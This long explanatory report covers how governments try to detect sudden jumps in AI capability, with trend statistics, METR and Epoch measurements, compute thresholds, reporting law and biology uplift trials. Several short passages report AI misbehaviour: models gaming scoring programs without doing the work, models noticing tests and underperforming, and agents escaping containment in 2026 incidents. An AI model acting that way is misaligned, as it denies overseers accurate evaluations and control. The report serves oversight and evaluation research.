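# How governments try to detect sudden jumps in AI capability, and the gaps in the law

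## What a sudden capability jump is and who wants to detect it

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is larger or faster than expected from the earlier trend. Governments care about jumps mostly because the new abilities might be misused. A model that becomes unexpectedly good at biology or at finding software flaws helps researchers and defenders, but it may also help someone make a pathogen or shut down a hospital's computers. Officials who learn of the change early have time to prepare before an attack.

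The worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, and most are American, which is why so much of the relevant law is American.

### From training run to release

To make a frontier model, developers first run an enormous body of text, code and images through a neural network, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. They then train it further to follow instructions, work through long problems and operate tools such as a web browser. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, and *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes such models as grown rather than built. Even a model's developers therefore have to test it to find out what it can do.

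Developers and users can discover a new ability at several points in a model's development and use. The earliest is during training, when developers can test saved copies of the model. The main round of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it normally does for users, comes at or near the end of training. By then, staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments, and this internal use can continue for some time before the public release. After release, users try things that nobody at the company thought of. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has said that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

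Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that new enhancement techniques can change the risk from a model even after its release. They wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information turns up.

Testing before release can miss abilities because a test can show that a model has an ability but can rarely show that it lacks one. The Centre for Future Generations uses lying as an example. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, but a hundred honest answers prove only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations. If a model would lie in 1% of such conversations, and the tests are independent samples of them, the probability that a hundred tests find no lies is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Detection is harder still when testers don't know what to look for. Results also depend on elicitation, which is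 the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, extra training or more computing time.

### Three things people call a jump

A model's capability can be measured by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. To illustrate the differences, suppose the best models' time horizon has been doubling every six months, from one hour in January to two in July and four the following January.

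Suppose that in July a company tests a model that can complete eight-hour tasks, four times the length the trend predicted. A single model this far above the trend is an outlier. Later models may improve at the old pace from this new level, or they may fall back on the original trend, in which case the outlier just reached its level a year early.

Now suppose July's model has a horizon of two hours, exactly on trend, but from then on the horizon doubles every three months. The best model's horizon reaches four hours in October and eight in January, when the old trend would have reached four. This is an acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. One model's result is not enough to detect it, because October's four hours, against an expected 2.8, could easily be noise.

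A jump can also appear without a new model. In July, somebody might give the January model better tools and more computing time and find that it can handle four-hour tasks, although its record shows one hour. This is a late discovery. The model's weights haven't changed, but its record was wrong. The trend line may be wrong too, since whoever under-tested one old model may have under-tested the rest.

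The trend is a straight line, log H = a + bt, where H is the horizon and t is time. An outlier is a point far above that line, an acceleration is an increase in the slope b, and a late discovery is a correction to a point already on the chart.

Each of these has to be detected differently. A good test before release, or better still before heavy internal use, can catch an outlier. Detecting an acceleration requires comparable measurements across a series of models. A late discovery involves no new training run or release, so laws whose duties begin with one of those events don't cover it, and officials would have to keep testing old models. If the developer has published the weights, the model can't be withdrawn even if the capability is found promptly.

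Researchers disagree about how predictable these jumps are. Kolt (2024), writing in a law review, described AI as a field of sudden and often unexpected developments, in which larger models and datasets have brought qualitatively different abilities such as translation and answering bar exam questions. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, were more inclined to see progress as foreseeable. They noted that the technologies then worrying governments had been in development for well over a decade, and that "scaling laws", formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, give a rough forecast of systems nobody has built yet. The Centre for Future Generations takes a middle position, saying that large models mostly improve gradually across their skills, but that some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi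 or doing complex arithmetic, have appeared or improved sharply after scaling up.

These positions are more compatible than they look. A scaling law forecasts average performance, but an official wants to know whether a model can help with one particular attack and can't infer that from the average. Smooth progress can also look sudden to anyone who rarely checks. On the invented trend above, an official who checked once a year would find a fourfold rise every time.

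### Why governments learn late

The developer has the model, the test results and the people who understand both. Officials can test an unreleased model only to the extent that the company gives them access. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists.

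Companies may also keep quiet because they fear leaks of trade secrets or regulatory liability, according to *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo to Congress by Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and Shaun Ee. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the European reporting duty covers.

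A shortage of expertise takes longer to fix. Concern about it is bipartisan. The conservative America First Policy Institute warned in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the government risks falling far behind the private sector, and it listed hiring technical experts among its priorities.

Three public bodies do much of the monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. It has voluntary agreements with most frontier developers to test models before launch, and an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner describes its purpose as an "early alert system". Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models for the government. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said it would not designate any system as safe, because evaluations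 alone cannot establish that. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives developers' reports of serious incidents.

### How the idea of state monitoring grew

None of those bodies existed in 2021, when Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should measure AI systematically, as they already measure inflation or road traffic. They thought the usual method of convening experts was too slow and haphazard. They distinguished between measurement, or gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring, or repeating the measurement over time so that changes stand out. A government that did both might notice, for example, that AI for cyberattack was advancing faster than AI for defence, and could put money into defence.

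Early warning was only one of six uses they listed, alongside others such as checking regulatory compliance and directing research funding. To get early warning, they would watch where developers were using large amounts of computing power, because this was a fair guide to what a finished language model could do.

Most of their plan relied on public material: published papers, benchmark scores and products on sale. They said in a footnote that they were not asking for privileged access to company information, though elsewhere they allowed that security work might involve industry sharing confidential information about emerging threats. The plan was reasonable for a field that published most of its work. However, it cannot find an ability that exists only in an unreleased model, and it would pick up a late discovery only if someone outside the company made it. They also predicted that government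 inaction would lead to a widening information gap and unpleasant surprises, resulting in "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

Two years later Whittlestone contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, along with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks. This paper asked for more. Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once they deploy it, and that the capabilities then spread. They called for registration and reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, outside scrutiny of models and a means of enforcement. Their definition of a frontier model included any highly capable model that *could* have dangerous abilities, because waiting for proof would defeat the purpose. They suggested using a very large amount of training computation as a first filter.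 They also proposed a possible safety standard under which developers would avoid large jumps in capability between model generations, but acknowledged that such practices were at an early stage.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published proposals for government monitoring in the same year. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, an old law for mobilising the defence industry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that it was unclear whether companies had to run safety tests or only report any they ran. CSET wanted Congress to write the duty into a statute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

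*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) is the most detailed design of the period. "Dual-use" here describes abilities that threaten security or public safety and may also serve defence. The scheme is modelled on the cybersecurity practice of reporting a software flaw to the people able to fix it before making it public. It has "finders", such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers; a "coordinator" in government who receives and sorts the reports; and "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. The Federation of American Scientists memo, a short version for Congress, would have made the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security the coordinator, at $8 million a year for between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report.

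The memo found no immediate concern in the models of the day, so it proposed a lean "fire alarm", better suited to large, discontinuous jumps, that Congress could later expand into continuous monitoring. A fire alarm is a sensible way to catch outliers but a poor way to catch accelerations or late discoveries, and the memo itself noted that agencies would need continuous monitoring to follow gradual gains and improvements made after training. The federal government has since become more worried, at least about hacking. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

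That August, Jack Titus, a policy fellow at the same federation, brought the argument to a general audience in a commentary for the news site Vox, *How would we even know if AI went rogue?* (Titus, 2024). He named three gaps in the United States. First, independent researchers lacked protection, and companies sometimes threatened to ban those who found safety flaws, so he wanted a legal safe harbour for good-faith work. Second, the government had no early warning system for improvements in capability, so he backed the clearinghouse at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Third, the government had no comprehensive way to collect reports of harm that AI systems had already caused, so he proposed a voluntary hub at NIST.

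The reliance on voluntary reporting has held up least well. After AI agents escaped containment in several incidents in 2026, LawAI called voluntary company reports insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate and a clearer view of internal use. Even mandatory incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, so they can't replace the capability warnings that Titus listed separately.

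People want a warning system for different reasons. Whittlestone and Clark were concerned with economic competitiveness as well as safety. O'Brien and colleagues want to give defenders more time. *The Closing Window* is about restraint, which requires the earliest warning of the three, before any developer has a system that can automate AI research.

### Measure, report, verify, decide, act

Whatever its purpose, a working system needs five steps. Someone measures a new ability, reports it to the government, and has people who don't work for the developer verify the finding. An official with authority then decides how to respond, and someone carries out the decision.

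The Federation of American Scientists memo illustrates most of this process with a worked example. A company finds during development that its model can detect and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems without human help. The company is worried about critical infrastructure, so it tells the coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency confirms that the model can find certain kinds of flaws in some older systems, then signs a priority contract with the developer and infrastructure operators to find and patch those flaws using the model.

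The first step is measurement, which O'Brien and colleagues conceded was weak. They listed an "evaluation gap" among the problems of 2024 but did not try to solve it. The experts they interviewed complained repeatedly that definitions of dangerous capability were too vague, which makes reporting unreliable. Companies afraid of liability may send the coordinator too many reports, while companies unsure of their legal protection may send none. Verification requires access to the model and staff who know how to test it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) so that agencies could run evaluations themselves or audit those run by companies.

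Assigning responsibility for a warning is easy to overlook because it looks like paperwork. In 2024 no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as models deceiving people or acting autonomously, and when no agency is responsible, even a verified warning can go unanswered. The memo proposed a lead agency for each type of threat, with anything that might kill hundreds or thousands of people referred to the President and the National Security Council. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an op-ed in the Oman Observer, proposes a federal council of company technologists and intelligence officials that would meet weekly and make decisions before it had complete information. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes adapting "indications and warning", the method intelligence agencies use to detect and track impending threats.

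Action can mean restricting access to the model, patching the systems it could attack, tightening export controls or preparing for an outbreak. In the memo's example, the action is a contract, and the developer cooperates throughout. It looks for the dangerous ability, volunteers what it finds and agrees to the remedy. If a developer declines to take any of these steps, the government needs the legal power to compel it.

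## How to tell a jump from the ordinary trend

A result counts as a jump only against a forecast. For a time horizon that doubles at a steady pace, the forecast is

h(t) = h0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

where h0 is the horizon at some starting date t0 and d is the doubling time. This is the straight-line trend log H = a + bt again, with the slope expressed as a doubling time.

### One point or a new slope

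Real models scatter around the line, partly because some are better than others and partly because every test is noisy. An analyst therefore fits the line to past models, works out how far they typically fall from it, and calculates a prediction interval. This is the range in which the next model should land, usually 95% of the time, if the old trend still holds. With distances counted in doublings, the interval extends above and below the forecast by

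c × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S)

Here s is the typical scatter, n is the number of past models, m is their average date, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that date. The multiplier c is roughly 2 (2.3 for ten models). Under the root, the 1 allows for the new model's own scatter, and the 1/n allows for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term allows for uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast is.

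Suppose ten models came out two months apart, with a doubling time of four months and a typical scatter of 0.4 doublings, or about a third. For a model released two months after the tenth, the formula gives a margin of 1.1 doublings either side of the forecast. Its horizon could therefore be anywhere from just under half to just over twice the forecast without being an outlier.

If the doubling time falls to two months right after the tenth model, the next three models will on average be 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 doublings above the old line. Only the third, six months after the change, falls outside its interval, which by then is 1.2 doublings either way. An analyst can do better by looking at the three together, since three high points in a row are less likely by chance than one. The usual method is to fit two lines joined at a breakpoint and compare their slopes, but one very strong model can tilt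 the second line enough to look like an acceleration.

The formula also assumes that testers measure the new model about as precisely as the old ones, but in practice they measure the newest and strongest models least precisely.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which publishes its results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, mostly in software and research (METR, 2026). It times skilled people on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For tasks without a successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

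Each AI model then tries each task, typically eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

where L is the length of the task. When L equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and it fixes the 80% horizon at h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with h of 12 hours and β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours.

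METR calculates a confidence interval by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve to each sample. The spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

People often misread the time horizon. It doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, as one of the original study's main authors pointed out in a January note for METR (2026). Horizons also differ between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software.

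The enlargement of the suite was an unplanned test of the method, because METR re-measured old models with new tasks. These are the doubling times it got, in days, with 95% intervals where it gave them:

| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 (reusing old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

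The measured rate of progress since 2023 rose by about 20%, although no model had changed. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, while the figure for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. An official who compared last year's chart with this year's might have mistaken the difference for a real acceleration.

The slope is still more trustworthy than the individual points. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the reanalysis could not address.

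Even a reliable average slope doesn't determine the shape of the curve. The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but argues that other growth curves also fit the data. The choice of curve matters for forecasts several years out, but much less for judging whether the next model is ahead of the trend.

### One scale for many benchmarks

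Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead combines many existing benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, into its Capabilities Index. It combines them because any one benchmark soon becomes too easy, and few models have been tested on the same set. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its staff co-wrote it.

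They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with both. Only differences between capability and difficulty matter, so the researchers set the zero point at the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande. The published index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

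The best models' capability rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the calculation uses neither dates nor computing power. The capability scores also tracked METR's results well. Ho and colleagues converted one scale to the other with an R² of 0.85, and by that conversion, a rise of 0.55 units a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

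Putting everything on one scale loses some detail. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A jump in a single skill, such as finding software flaws, would barely move the index if few of its benchmarks tested that skill.

### How soon could anyone detect an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated models whose capability began improving twice as fast on a known date. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks, added noise, and used their method to look for the change. If every model accelerated and the noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months.

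Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, so a jump may take longer to detect if one company pulls ahead of the rest.

The researchers then ran the method on data with no acceleration, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average (range 14% to 54%). They concluded that it could flag possible accelerations for further investigation but needed to be combined with other evidence.

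On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold rise just missed the twofold threshold for an alarm. METR's data also suggest a change in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. So the trend depends on the start date the analyst chooses. Almost every recent model looks like a jump compared with the slower trend from before 2024, but most look ordinary compared with the newer one.

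An outsider with data only on released models could also mistake an acceleration for an outlier. In November 2026 METR reported on 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. Its main estimate, quoted in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi pointed out that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up at one of them, Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks adding the unreleased models makes that reading untenable. Adding them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

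METR gave two caveats about the figure, which Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

The step that Zvi mentioned caused a public argument when it happened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February 2026 with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the trend predicted about 16 hours by late March. Changing the doubling time makes little difference over so short a gap. A three-month doubling time gives about 18 hours, and a seven-month one gives about 14.

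Before METR published a result, forecasts of Claude Mythos's time horizon varied widely. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted 16 hours, based on the relation between general capability scores and time horizons in earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted 87 hours, and noted that in Anthropic's own tests the model had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

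METR then reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The bottom of that range is about 0.9 doublings below the forecast and the top is about 1.8 above it, so the model could be anywhere from nearly four months behind the trend to seven months ahead of it. The interval covers about 2.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress, which is too wide to either show or rule out a jump of the size people were arguing about. The 87-hour estimate lies above the interval, but METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper end came from the fitted curve and not from tasks of that length.

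Two other measures gave clearer but conflicting results. Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch's index, as Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, citing a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. But it was above the trend in results on UK AISI's series of cyberattack tasks.

The general index and the cyber series can both be right, because the index averages dozens of benchmarks and would dilute a large gain in hacking. Mythos was most likely a jump in cyber capability and roughly on trend in general capability. The cyber series is the relevant one for officials worried about attacks on hospitals, who would have missed the warning if they had consulted only the general index.

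### Why the measures go blind

METR's trouble measuring Mythos began with a shortage of tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Testers need some tasks that a model passes and some that it fails to locate its limit. Opus 4.6 had already solved several of the hardest tasks in the suite, and Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around its estimated limit ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up in those months was real or a statistical artefact.

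As Marcus pointed out, the suite still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success instead of 50%, but requiring a higher success rate helps less than it seems to. METR derives the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not an independent measurement. A 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks.

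Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to write and to test on people. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the overall estimate. When METR (2026) reviewed its own method in March, it found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

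Curve fitting can also distort a model's measured horizon. The post *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a measured 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours and this dragged the whole curve down. METR found that changing Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes into passes reduced its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better, because the curve could then be steeper.

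Cheating is harder to correct for. A model may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, and some of the tasks that METR rewrote or removed in January had made this too easy. Counting such runs as passes overstates what the model can do, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut.

Weak elicitation lowers test scores. METR saw a mild case of this when it moved to new testing software, which gives models their instructions and tools in a slightly different way. On identical tasks, GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, scored significantly higher with the old software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9 minutes with the old software and 6 minutes with the new. A routine software change caused this difference, so a determined attempt to draw out more ability might change the scores much more.

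A model may also detect that it is being tested, and could then behave more carefully than it would in use or perform below its ability. Adding more tasks reduces random noise but doesn't correct this bias. If the effect were the same for every model, the trend line would be at the wrong level but have the right slope. If newer models detect tests more often and underperform as a result, evaluators could miss an acceleration.

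Most of these tests are also biased because they use tasks a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. The length of research tasks the models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The old pattern continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of about a working week. Models did worse on work that called for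 judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### An older dispute about sudden abilities

Some sharp jumps come from how testers score the results. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. They said nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. The following year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

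A model's smooth improvement on each step of a task can look like a jump when a test counts only fully correct answers. For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.7^10, or 3%, of the time. At 0.9 per digit, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time, and at 0.99, 90% of the time.

The reply explains much of the surprise, but the jumps can still be harmful. An attack that requires ten steps also fails if any one of them fails, so officials need to know when the chance of completing all ten rises sharply. They can get earlier notice by scoring each step separately.

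### Training computation as an early signal

A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, so a compute threshold, unlike these tests, can bring a model to officials' notice before there is anything to test. The amount of computation is also hard to dispute and, on average, informative about capability. In the data of Ho and colleagues, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Their central estimate is that ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units of capability, or eight months of ordinary progress, though they based this on just three families of Meta's LLaMA models.

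The computation needed to train an equally good model falls over time, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold a year, within a very wide range of 1 to 50. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of between 3 and 60. At sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, far below a threshold fixed at 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation.

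Developers can also improve a model by letting it work longer on each problem, without adding to its training compute. *The Closing Window* nevertheless bases its plan for restraining AI on training thresholds. It accepts that governments would have to keep lowering them, and that the approach would fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. It also expects restrictions on AI research to be necessary, so a threshold would need other measures to support it as a long-term barrier.

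Officials who tracked only training computation would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. A computation threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, provided that somebody revises it often and testers also look at strong models below it.

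### False alarms and missed jumps

Making a detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. The false-alarm rate in the Rosetta Stone simulations was 38%. At that rate, if a real acceleration occurred in one period out of ten and the method caught nine of every ten, officials would get 9 true alarms and about 34 false ones over a hundred periods, so roughly four in five alarms would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the twofold threshold already missed the 2024 break.

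The value of such a detector depends on what officials do when it goes off. If acting on a false alarm does harm F and missing a real jump does harm M, acting makes sense when the probability of a real jump is above F/(F + M). If missing a jump would be 20 times as harmful as rerunning some tests unnecessarily, this threshold is about 5%, so an alarm that is right one time in five justifies rerunning them. Wrongly blocking a release does far more harm. If it would be as harmful as missing a jump, the threshold is 50%, and the same alarm does not justify blocking the release.

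False alarms also become more common as officials track more measures and models. A model exactly on trend has a 2.5% chance of scoring above the 95% prediction interval on any one measure. Officials who track ten measures for a dozen new models a year should expect about three such scores, even if the trend has not changed. They could reduce false alarms by waiting until several measures show a jump, but they would then have dismissed the cyber result for Mythos.

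## Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability

A time horizon for software work, or a score on a general index, doesn't tell officials whether a model could help someone make a weapon. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, they need to know the model's uplift, which is how much better people do a task with its help than without it. Researchers often express this as a ratio:

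uplift = chance of success with the model / chance of success without it

People in the comparison group can normally use the internet, because anyone can already look up a lot of biology and chemistry there. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing to what people can do with the internet alone. Nobody can ethically measure the ratio for a real weapon, so testers use safer substitutes. Tests with more realistic substitutes take longer.

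### From exam questions to laboratory work

The quickest method is to give the model a fixed set of knowledge questions with known answers, which can produce a score within hours or days. A low score is reassuring. A researcher explained in a post for METR (2026) that, until recently, companies could help rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than biology experts. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a user could get it from the model or apply it in a laboratory.

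In expert-graded tasks, the model might have to plan an experiment or work out why one failed, and specialists judge whether its answer would work. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Both methods can expose mistakes that a multiple-choice test would miss, but they take days or weeks of scarce experts' time, and the experts have to guess how well a less skilled user would do.

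Only a trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, then compare how many succeed. Some trials take place entirely on computers, including one that Scale Labs ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and academics from Oxford and Berkeley. In that trial, non-experts with AI did better than trained experts on several benchmarks, and consistently beat a group that had only internet search. The models' refusals don't seem to have hindered them much. A laboratory trial also tests whether people can do the physical work, and takes months.

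Developers combine these methods. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the published report on the model's testing, covered tests ranging from knowledge questions to uplift trials. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the level that called for stricter safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT; Götting et al., 2025) is the most cited question set in this debate. Its 322 expert-written questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work.

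The test's designers compared models with virologists, who answered questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of them. This figure is o3's rank among the virologists, not the share of questions it got right. The rank leaves little room to detect a later jump, because a better model can only go from beating 94% of the virologists to beating all of them.

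By February 2026, newer models outperformed experts on most of the main biology benchmarks, according to METR, and models beat experts on most new benchmarks within months. These benchmarks could once clearly show that a model wasn't dangerous, but they can't do so for a model that has passed them.

A question-based test also cannot clearly show that a model has a dangerous capability, because the questions use technical language and come from people who know what to ask. A novice may not know which question matters, or notice when the answer is wrong.

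### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to find out whether the models' knowledge helps in a laboratory. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation. One of the study's two funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

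The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

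The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2% of that group), compared with five without models (6.6%).

That is an uplift of 0.79, but the figure means little because so few people succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each one, so one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

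The detailed results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group did so about six days sooner. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42, where 1 means no effect. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase to more than two and a half times the baseline, but the model gave an 85.5% probability that the uplift was above 1.

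This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a very large effect on novices. METR reports that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. It does not settle whether later models are dangerous. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because specialised biology tools have since improved and people may get better at using AI. In their trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

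### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

Whether a better model would change the result depends on why the 2025 models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. The cell culture results fit it less well, because more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task the researchers had expected novices to struggle with for lack of tacit knowledge.

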